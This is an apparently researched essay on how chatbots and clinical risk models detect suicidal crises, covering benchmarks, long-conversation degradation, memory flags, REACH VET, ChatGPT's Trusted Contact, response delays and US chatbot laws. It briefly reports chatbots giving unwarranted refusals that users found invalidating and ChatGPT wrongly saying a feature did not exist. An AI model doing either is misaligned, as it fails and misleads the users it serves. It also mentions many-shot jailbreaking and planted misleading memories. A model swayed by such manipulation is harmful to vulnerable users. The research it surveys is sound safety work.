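All of these tests use messages that clinicians, researchers or language models wrote or selected for testing, and people in a real crisis may write differently. To address this, a research team in early 2026 reran four published sets of safety tests on a general-purpose model and on an assistant built for mental health support, then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with that assistant. The team pointed out that nobody knew how the wording in such tests relates to what users write.

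Audits of real conversations can also overlook a crisis that first appears as bad news, because reviewers can count a miss only when the text gives some reason to think the person was in danger. If a user asked about flats, received a list of letting agencies and left, a reviewer would file the conversation under housing, just as a filter would. To find out what happened to the user, auditors would have to follow up outside the chat.

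Unlike the simulated tests, audits can include many people who mention bad news but are coping. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies. Its own benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covers a wider range of conversations, including ones about difficult relationships and everyday stress. These conversations could serve as a control group for a test of crisis detection if someone scored the replies for unnecessary alarm as well as helpfulness.

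### The experiment that is missing

The earlier table of sudden and slow crises, with and without a visible record, shows where the tests fall. For a chatbot, a record means whatever it can read about the person's past, in this conversation or in stored ones:

| | Record the chatbot can read | No record the chatbot can read |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis comes on quickly | Judd and colleagues, when the event follows the history | Moore and colleagues' job-loss case; perhaps some of the grief and trauma conversations in Rein and colleagues |
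| Crisis builds slowly | Judd and colleagues, in part | The chronic distress conversations in Rein and colleagues |

The other tests don't belong in any one cell. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sort messages by what the user expresses, Transluce by the simulated user's state, SIM-VAIL by vulnerability and intent, and VERA-MH by level of risk. Mpathic's results separate plain signs from subtle ones. A score from any of them would average sudden and slow crises together.

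None of these tests varies the history and the event separately while keeping the request the same. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Every user would make the same request, such as help finding a one-room flat by the end of the week. In half the conversations, the chatbot could read that the user was treated for depression and once attempted suicide, and in the other half it would have no information about the past. Within each half, half the users would say that their partner left this morning, and the rest that they start a new job on Monday. Half the users in each of these four groups would also give an indirect sign of danger, such as feeling trapped with no way out, and the rest would be the controls.

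That makes eight versions of the same conversation. The researchers would record how often the chatbot checks on the user in each. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| History | Break-up this morning | Checks on user, sign of danger present | Checks on user, no sign of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 85% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 55% | 10% |
| No | No | 50% | 5% |

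The middle column shows sensitivity, and the last column shows false alarms. A chatbot with these results would miss nearly half of the people in Paul's position, but only a tenth of those who had a history as well as the same break-up and feeling of being trapped. A history raises the detection rate by 35 points with or without a break-up, while a break-up raises it by only five. In effect, this chatbot would flag people based on their history, even though it reads today's message. It would also check on someone like Ines in 30% of ordinary conversations about a flat.

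A different chatbot might detect 85% of the people in each of the four groups with a sign of danger and raise few false alarms in any of them. That would be good evidence against the worry about sudden crises, at least for people who give some hint. This conclusion depends on the controls, because a chatbot that checked on everybody who mentioned a break-up would also do well in the third row of the middle column.

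To reliably tell a 50% detection rate from a 60% one, the experiment would need nearly 400 independent conversations in each of the eight groups, or about 3,100 for each model. Transluce ran about 650 for each model variant, so the experiment is feasible for a few models but not for 77. The conversations would also have to cover many kinds of request and event, because a model might respond very differently to a dismissal or a diagnosis than to a question about flats.

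As with risk scores, how many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If 20,000 of a chatbot's users had bad news in a given week and the chatbot wrongly flagged 10% of them, about 2,000 people would get a kind sentence they didn't need, or a human reviewer would have 2,000 extra chats to read.

The simulated users would also need to be able to reply. If the chatbot asks Paul how he is coping, he may say he has been thinking about ending his life, which would give every filter described above something to detect. Researchers could count how often one question brings out a disclosure missing from the first message, and compare the rates for users with and without a history.

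## Whether a long record helps or hinders in spotting a sudden change

Many people use the same chatbot for months, so it may hold a long record of what someone has said by the time a crisis begins. That record could help a model interpret an ambiguous message. If Ines wrote in March that she wanted to die, and in April asks a factual question that most people ask for innocent reasons, the question could be a sign that she is at risk. But a long record could also make a sudden change harder to spot. If Paul sends a worrying message after two hundred untroubled ones about recipes and football, a model may give it too little weight.

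The odds formula used for the job-loss case shows how much a record could be worth. Keep its invented figures, with 1 in 10,000 users suicidal and suicidal people 100 times as likely to ask the factual question, and suppose also that 40% of suicidal users have mentioned suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in recent months, against 2% of other users. A disclosure then multiplies the odds by 20 (40% / 2%), and a long record without one multiplies them by 0.61 (60% / 98%). The chance that the user is suicidal comes out like this:

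| Today's message | No record | Record with a disclosure | Long record, no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| The factual question | 1% | 17% | 0.6% |

The record gives the chatbot a good reason to ask Ines how she is before answering the question, and hardly any reason to interrupt when she wants a recipe. Paul is worse off with the record, because a year of untroubled chats makes him look safer than a stranger who asks the same thing, although those chats can't reflect what happened this morning.

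Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested whether real chatbots benefit from earlier messages. They scripted twelve users with five messages each. Eight users moved from vague distress to acute danger, and four were very distressed but never suicidal. ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao received the messages in three ways: only the latest message, all the messages so far in one prompt with an instruction to consider all of them, or an ordinary running conversation that included the chatbot's own replies.

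| | Latest message only | Messages gathered in one prompt | Running conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal user pointed to suitable help in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Reply recognised the risk (messages 3 to 5) | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Reply saw suicide risk in a user who was not suicidal | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The running conversation contained everything the user had said, yet the chatbots did little better with it than with the latest message alone, so they evidently made little use of the earlier messages. Liu and colleagues can't say why, because the gathered prompt differed from the running conversation in several ways, including the instruction. Results also varied a lot between chatbots. With the running conversation, Doubao gave timely help to seven fewer of the eight suicidal users than with the gathered prompt, and Gemini to three fewer, but ChatGPT to one more.

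Earlier messages also led the chatbots to flag risk that wasn't there. Dividing the second row by the third gives a rough likelihood ratio of 5.6 for the latest message alone and 3.9 for the gathered messages. With more history, the chatbots caught more people at risk, but each flag was weaker evidence of risk. The study included only four non-suicidal users, too few to be sure of this. Every scripted record covered only the build-up to the present state, so the study can't show how a year of unrelated chat would affect the detection of a sudden disclosure.

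### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT now has something like the gathered prompt, spread over separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes "safety summaries", which work roughly like this:

1. A user says something in one chat that suggests possible suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI's mental health advisers helped decide what should prompt a summary, but the company hasn't published the rule.
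2. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about it. The note is not meant for personalising replies or as a general memory.
3. The system keeps the note for "a limited time", which OpenAI doesn't specify.
4. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern that the note bears on, ChatGPT takes it into account. It may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest safer options.

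Summaries of earlier chats can help in a sudden crisis once the person has disclosed something. For example, Paul might write in the morning that he doesn't see the point of anything, close the chat, and that night open a new one with a question that looks harmless on its own. A note from the morning could connect the two. Before such notes existed, ChatGPT might have answered the question without knowing what he had written earlier.

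OpenAI reports that in its internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The earlier messages were still in the conversation, so the improvement probably comes mostly from training ChatGPT to use them. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

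OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses or from 60% to 90%, which would be far more reassuring. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a 50% relative gain means the earlier version gave the intended reply at most two thirds of the time in the long conversations, and the equivalent limit for the tests across conversations is 72%. OpenAI built these tests to be difficult, so ChatGPT presumably fails less often in ordinary use.

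The tests also covered only situations in which risk became clearer over time, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for sudden crises. A person in a first crisis has no earlier concerns to summarize. If Paul's first message today is the question about flats, even a perfect system of summaries would not help ChatGPT notice his risk, but it would help with Ines, widening the gap in how well ChatGPT detects the two.

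### A disclosure after 200 turns

In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. For example, it might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) examined the related question of whether a model can still recognise suicidal ideation late in a conversation.

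They took 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, that clinicians had checked. They inserted these into eight transcripts, five from real psychotherapy and three synthetic, after anything from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then had the same task, to say whether the statement contained suicidal ideation. The researchers had registered their plan in advance. They scored the answers by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

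F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

A perfect score is 1, and someone with 86% on both measures would score 0.86.

The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as conversations grew longer, including the larger and newer models, though these did better overall. But the best models started high, and eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. For this narrow task, a company would therefore do better with a good model than with a typical clinician, even late in a conversation. The decline matters more for weaker models and for much longer conversations.

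The decline depended on what came before the statement, not just its length. Kalinich and colleagues tested twelve of the top models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns with different kinds of content. The largest drop came after adversarial content, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a conversation with examples of a model misbehaving so that it will misbehave in its next reply. Other work suggests that earlier context can affect a model's judgement. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed real chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies when it received more of the preceding conversation.

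Restating the instructions raised the median F1 by 0.12 in therapy conversations, recovering 89% of the drop, but by only 0.08 after many-shot jailbreaking, recovering 38%. The models had therefore typically lost around 0.13 in therapy conversations and 0.21 after jailbreaking. In ordinary conversations, most of the drop seems to occur because the model follows its instructions less closely as text accumulates. A developer could avoid this by having a separate model check each new message with fresh instructions.

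The method tests sudden disclosures fairly because the researchers placed the same kinds of statement at different depths, whether or not the conversation had been leading up to them. It is less like Paul's case in that the models were told to look for suicidal ideation, while a chatbot helping him to find a flat has a different job. His question about flats would also count as a statement without ideation, so a model that ignored it would be marked correct. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, so a fall in F1 doesn't by itself show which became more common.

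### Comparing people with their own past

Software can also use a long record to work out what is normal for a person and look for departures from it. This is close to what Pisani and colleagues call risk state. Researchers have worked on detecting such departures since 2022 through shared tasks at the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych), where teams test their systems on the same data.

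*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022) defines two kinds of "moment of change", and later tasks adopted its definitions. A switch is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative or the reverse. An escalation is a gradual move from neutral or negative to more negative, or from neutral or positive to more positive. Annotators read a person's posts in order and mark where the mood changes compared with the recent past. In an example in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023), a user's mood turns sharply from positive to negative in one post and stays low for the next few, so the annotator marks a switch at that post.

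*LiFT* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to follow change over time, includes rules for labelling. A new topic alone isn't a change of mood, and stronger wording isn't an escalation unless the distress is more severe. The first post in a timeline is always labelled "no change" because there is nothing to compare it with. Under these rules, Paul's question about flats would be only a new topic. If he had never used the chatbot before today, even an openly desperate first message would be labelled "no change".

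*Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (2022) reports that the task used timing-sensitive scoring and linked the changes to people's level of suicide risk. Post-by-post results usually appear as macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. If nine posts in ten showed no change, a system that always predicted "no change" would be right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 over the three labels would be about 0.32.

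*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which again asked teams to detect both abrupt switches and gradual escalations. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how strongly each post expressed healthy and unhealthy states of mind, then trained simple classifiers on the ratings for several neighbouring posts. Their best entry came fourth on this part of the task with a macro F1 of 0.572, which only matched the strongest of the organisers' three reference systems (0.272, 0.365 and 0.572).

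Ziaei Bideh and colleagues found switches consistently harder to detect than escalations. This is discouraging for detecting sudden crises, though part of the gap may come from the method. Their best escalation detector could also use posts written after the one it was judging, which a live system can't do. The switch detector in the same entry could not use later posts. The data were also limited to 30 Reddit users for training and ten for testing. An older collection from the peer-support network TalkLife is much larger, with 500 timelines and 18,702 posts, according to *Sig-Networks Toolkit* (2023).

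Finding the moment of change is also difficult within a single conversation. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians annotated 600 conversations that GPT-5 had written from Reddit posts, marking the turn where a possible crisis first showed and the turn where its type became clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the standard models tested, had an F1 of 0.70 for identifying the crises in a conversation and 0.57 when it also had to pick the right turn.

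An invented week shows how a detector of change can disagree with a fixed threshold. Suppose software scores the distress in each day's messages from 0 to 10. The fixed threshold flags any score of 7 or more. The change detector flags any score at least three points above the person's own average for the previous four days:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Fixed threshold | Change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
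| Paul, whose partner leaves on Friday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No flag | Flags Friday |
| Ines, in a long bad spell | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | Flags four days | No flag |
| A man getting steadily worse | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Flags Friday | No flag |

On Friday Paul scores 5, four points above his average of 1, so the change detector catches him, although a 5 would be unremarkable in someone else. Ines may need help more than either of the others, but her score is unchanged from her average of 7. The third man is only 2.5 points above his average, because the average has been rising with him. Running both rules would flag all three, but it would also flag everyone whom either rule flags by mistake. Paul's 5 depends on his showing some distress. If he only asks about flats, he might score 1 on Friday as well.

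A longer record makes a change detector more reliable. Suppose someone's daily scores vary randomly around a steady average, following a bell curve. A detector that flagged any day at least three standard deviations above the average would raise a false alarm about once in 740 days if it was given the true average, once in 630 if it estimated the average from the previous 30 days, and once in 270 if it used only the previous four. Paul's untroubled year, which makes him look safe in the odds calculation, would therefore help a change detector detect a sudden change in him.

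### When a flag outlasts the crisis

The opposite mistake is to treat someone as still in danger because they once were. Ines might recover, and a year later her ordinary complaints about work might set off a crisis message because of what she wrote in March.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly a flag goes out of date. In two groups of people using Sona, a mental health chatbot, 214 reported on an initial questionnaire that they had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Of the 130 who answered again 30 days later, 67 (52%) reported no such thoughts. Some may have been hiding them, and the 84 who didn't answer could have been doing better or worse. Still, a system that kept assuming current suicidal thoughts would have been wrong about perhaps half of these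 people within a month and right about the other half, so no single expiry date for flags would suit everyone.

Sona deals with this by limiting what old information can do. After each conversation, a separate language model reads the transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician. It also receives earlier alerts, stored memories and up to five summaries of past conversations, but these can't trigger an alert without support from the current conversation. The odds table at the start of this section gives a reason for this rule, since a past disclosure raised the odds for an ordinary request only from 0.01% to 0.2%.

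The rule doesn't prevent mistakes when a user brings up their history in the current conversation. A clinician contacted one user after an alert, but the user told the researchers that they had not been in crisis: "I was just talking about my history". The user was surprised by how quickly the contact came and found it a little heartwarming.

Glasner and colleagues tested the alert model on a set of conversations from Byun and colleagues that distinguishes past crises from current ones. The model flagged all 58 conversations with current, active suicidal ideation and only two of the 309 without a current crisis or warning sign. Around half of those 309 must have involved a past crisis or warning sign, because Byun and colleagues count only 160 conversations with none of any kind. That is encouraging, but most of the past events in the collection are abuse or sexual violence. Only 15 of its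 713 labels mark past suicidal ideation, and 27 mark past self-harm. The conversations also include no stored record from earlier chats, the source of an old flag.

Models can also mistake a current risk for a past one. In one of Byun and colleagues' examples, a user describes an abusive ex-partner in the past tense. The clinicians judged the abuse to be ongoing, but all six models shown placed it in the past. A system tuned strongly to discount old flags might make more of these mistakes.

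Other studies address the question only indirectly. In Liu and colleagues' test, chatbots raised more false alarms about non-suicidal users when they saw those users' earlier messages. But these users had never been suicidal, so the messages contained distress and no old crisis. OpenAI tested whether safety summaries made ordinary chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. That average could easily hide an occasional unwarranted warning to someone who has recovered. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could carry over into a person's later chats.

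*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI assistants rely on misleading memories, using 108 questions in seven areas, including mental health. Across all seven areas, misleading memories led GPT-4o to give unsafe answers to 89% of the questions in the first round. The researchers planted those memories, so the figure shows how far a model will trust a bad record, not how often real records are bad.

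No published study appears to have measured how often a stored flag makes a recovered user's ordinary messages look dangerous. An easy test would be to give a chatbot the same harmless message with no record, with a disclosure from last week, and with a disclosure from two years ago followed by signs of recovery, then count the unnecessary warnings in each case.

A long record might also protect people who are recovering. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* argues that developers should judge the direction of a whole conversation. Someone who is moving towards other ways of coping may still describe past self-harm, and a filter that looks at one message at a time would flag it. The paper also notes that a conversation can drift towards danger without any single message crossing a threshold.

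Wrong flags can hurt the person flagged. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who used chatbots for mental health support said refusals felt invalidating when the chatbot had misread their intent. One participant called ChatGPT's replies "insulting" after it steered them away from talking about religious practices that mattered to them, and wanted the system to ask what a person means before refusing.

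Part of the trouble with a long record is that it can store conclusions instead of dated facts. "Ines wrote on 3 March that she wanted to die" stays true, and remains a sound reason to think her standing risk is raised, even if "Ines is suicidal" is false by April. A chatbot with the dated version could ask her how things are now and add her answer to the note. Her answer shouldn't erase what she said in March, because many people in danger deny it.

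## What a flag sets in motion, and whether it comes in time

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag sets in motion. In the earlier example of a million chatbot users, about 10,000 were flagged wrongly. Showing those users a crisis line number would do little harm. Messaging their relatives would frighten families and lead some users to stop confiding in the chatbot, and sending police to their homes would be very hard to justify.

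Researchers know most about how health systems respond to flags. In these systems, the flag comes from a patient's history and leads to extra attention from a clinician.

### What REACH VET changed

After REACH VET flags a veteran, the clinician can offer a safety plan, closer monitoring of stressful events and help with coping. Staff tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017. By December 2018 they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%.

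McCarthy and colleagues could not simply compare patients before and after a flag. A recent attempt or hospital stay raises a patient's score, so people tend to join the list at their worst and improve afterwards whether or not anyone helps them. The researchers therefore ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged. For both periods they also took the patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. Then they compared the share of each group with a documented suicide attempt in the six months before and the six months after joining it:

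| Change in the share with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2015, no programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| 2017 to 2018, with the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the programme's effect at a ten-point drop. The study's triple-differences design puts it at two points, or five after adjusting for age and sex, and the researchers emphasise the five. The adjustment made an oddly large difference, given that the groups hardly differed in age or sex, and the true effect could well be nearer two. However, staff who pay closer attention to patients may record more of their attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

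The programme also seems to have led to about one fewer psychiatric admission for every 12 or 13 flagged patients, and to slightly fewer emergency visits and missed appointments.

There was no sign of an effect on deaths. Of 30,288 flagged patients, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the patients whom the model would have flagged before the programme. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the comparison to 266,246 observations and up to two years:

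| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

A ratio below 1 would favour the programme. All three ranges include 1, but they don't rule out a modest benefit, and the 24-month range extends to a 32% reduction. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. They also suggest that the programme may do less for the people most likely to die, who are older and more often male than people who survive an attempt.

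Even a perfect response to flags could not prevent most suicides among VHA patients, because most patients who die by suicide are not flagged. A flag can help in a sudden crisis if it has already led to a safety plan. Among flagged patients with no plan in the previous two years, 16.8% had a new one within six months, compared with 12.8% before the programme, so about five in six still had none.

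### A pop-up at the neurology clinic

A history-based flag can also be shown to a doctor who is about to see the patient. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. They knew of no earlier randomised trial of such a system.

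When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details. Between August 2022 and February 2023 the estimate was 2% or higher at 596 of 7,732 visits. The software randomly assigned each of these visits to trigger either an icon in the patient's summary panel or the same icon plus a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician.

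| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment appeared in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits, so the icon alone appears not to have helped. The pop-up clearly worked as a prompt, although the notes contain no record of nearly half of the clinicians' decisions to assess. Clinicians who see too many pop-ups also start to ignore them.

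The trial was too small to show whether the extra assessments prevented any attempts. Walsh and colleagues found no suicide attempts or suicidal ideation in the 30 days after any of the visits, although the model's average predicted risk of about 3.3% implied that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide. The study may have missed attempts that were treated elsewhere or not at all, but the model probably greatly overstated the risk in these clinics.

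A patient's history triggers the pop-up, but the pop-up prompts the doctor to ask about the present. A patient whose marriage ended last night could then tell the doctor, while a monthly list would miss it. This works only if the patient has an appointment that day, has a record worrying enough to trigger the alert, and answers honestly.

Better evidence may come from a trial in three US health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* explains that, in usual care, the process may stop if a patient skips the depression questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts. The trial will test adding a risk model. In a stepped-wedge design, sites switch to the new approach at different times in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison.

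### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

Message-based flags can set off a response on any day, whether or not the person sees a doctor. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how one such response works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. The contact gets an invitation and has a week to accept it, and the feature is inactive until then.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
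3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and encourages the contact to check in, with a link to expert guidance. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

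The human review, the warning to the user and the short message limit the harm from a wrong flag. The user also chose the contact beforehand, which makes the message much less intrusive than an unexpected call from the police.

But users have to know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that, as of September, ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account heard nothing about it during sign-up. When they asked in voice mode, the chatbot at first replied that it saw no such feature and suggested they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

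The people most likely to enrol in Trusted Contact are those who already know they might need it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her peer support groups wanted a contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, partly because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. So although Trusted Contact responds to the present message, whom it can help probably depends a good deal on the user's history. Ines might well have signed up, but Paul had no reason to before this morning.

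If Paul had signed up, he might have chosen his partner. The alert would then go to the person who had just left him, unless he had changed his settings that day. If someone enrols in the middle of a crisis, no alert can go out until the contact accepts. OpenAI could reduce both problems by inviting every user to enrol and allowing a second contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

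### When clinicians call

Sona, the mental health chatbot described earlier, sends its alerts to clinicians, who phone the user. Glasner and colleagues report that clinicians first tried to reach the user about 11 minutes after an alert on average, and always within an hour. The clinicians reached only 31% of the people who triggered an alert in the first group, and 42% in the second, where they also sent text messages.

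The people reached were seldom in immediate danger. Of 71 completed assessments in the second group, 30 found no sign of suicide risk and only one found current suicidal thoughts. That person had not answered calls, emails or texts after an alert a month earlier. This time they replied by text and described concrete plans, but declined a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Local police visited the person, who denied any suicidal intent and did not go to hospital. The visit may have been justified, but it was much more intrusive than giving someone a hotline number.

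Clinicians in another app study had more success reaching participants. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* reports on a treatment trial for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. A weekly survey in the app triggered 12 alerts, and clinicians reached the participant within hours in all but one case. They judged everyone they reached to be at low risk. These participants had signed up for treatment, which may have made them more likely to answer the phone.

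Many of the people whom Sona's clinicians couldn't reach went on using the chatbot. In the first group, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with it. The chatbot could therefore still ask how they were, though their continued use doesn't show that they were safe.

### Minutes, hours and months

The momentary studies described earlier suggest that a severe state lasts somewhere between one and three hours on average. If such states end at random, at a constant rate, the share still under way after a delay is:

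share still under way = e^(−delay / average length)

The table applies this to four kinds of response, using an average of 3.0 hours and then the shorter estimate of 1.4 hours. The delay starts when the system has something to react to.

| Response | Delay | Still under way, 3.0-hour average | Still under way, 1.4-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's own reply | Seconds | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
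| Clinician's first call, as with Sona | 11.5 minutes | 94% | 87% |
| Trusted Contact, if review takes the full hour | 1 hour | 72% | 49% |
| Monthly risk list | About 15 days until the next run | 0% | 0% |

An alert at a clinic visit appears within seconds of check-in, but the next appointment may be weeks away. With Trusted Contact, the contact also has to read the message. If that takes another hour, the figures fall to 51% and 24%.

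For Sona, whether people answer matters far more than the few minutes before a clinician calls. Only a few severe states would end during that delay, while more than half of the people who triggered alerts were never reached. Staffing also matters, since Sona's clinicians worked around the clock from Monday to Friday but eight of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived at the weekend.

The formula undervalues slower responses because dangerous hours can recur over a bad week, and a friend who turns up the next morning may still be there for the next one. It also overvalues fast responses, since a reply within seconds may be poor or may answer only the question about flats. Every delay in the table except the monthly one starts with a message that the software flagged as a sign of danger.

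### What the law requires

California and New York already require some chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol on suicide and self-harm, which must include a referral to crisis services "if the user expresses" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses to an AI companion, and a referral when either is detected. Neither law mentions the user's history. The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of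 Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

If someone like Paul said in one sentence that he wanted to die, the duty would apply to him as much as to Ines. If he asked only about a flat, neither law would clearly require anything. California's definition also excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so a letting agency's bot would probably be exempt even if he told it he wanted to die.

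In September 2026 California added a law for minors. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, written before the final vote, if the parent's and child's accounts are connected, the operator would notify the parent within 12 hours of the child's account showing a substantial risk. That wording is broader than "if the user expresses" and could cover a pattern across several chats. The deadline is long compared with a short crisis. Even with the three-hour average,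 only about 2% of severe states would still be under way after 12 hours.

From July 2027, the 2025 California law also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Those counts will not include people in danger whom the chatbots missed.
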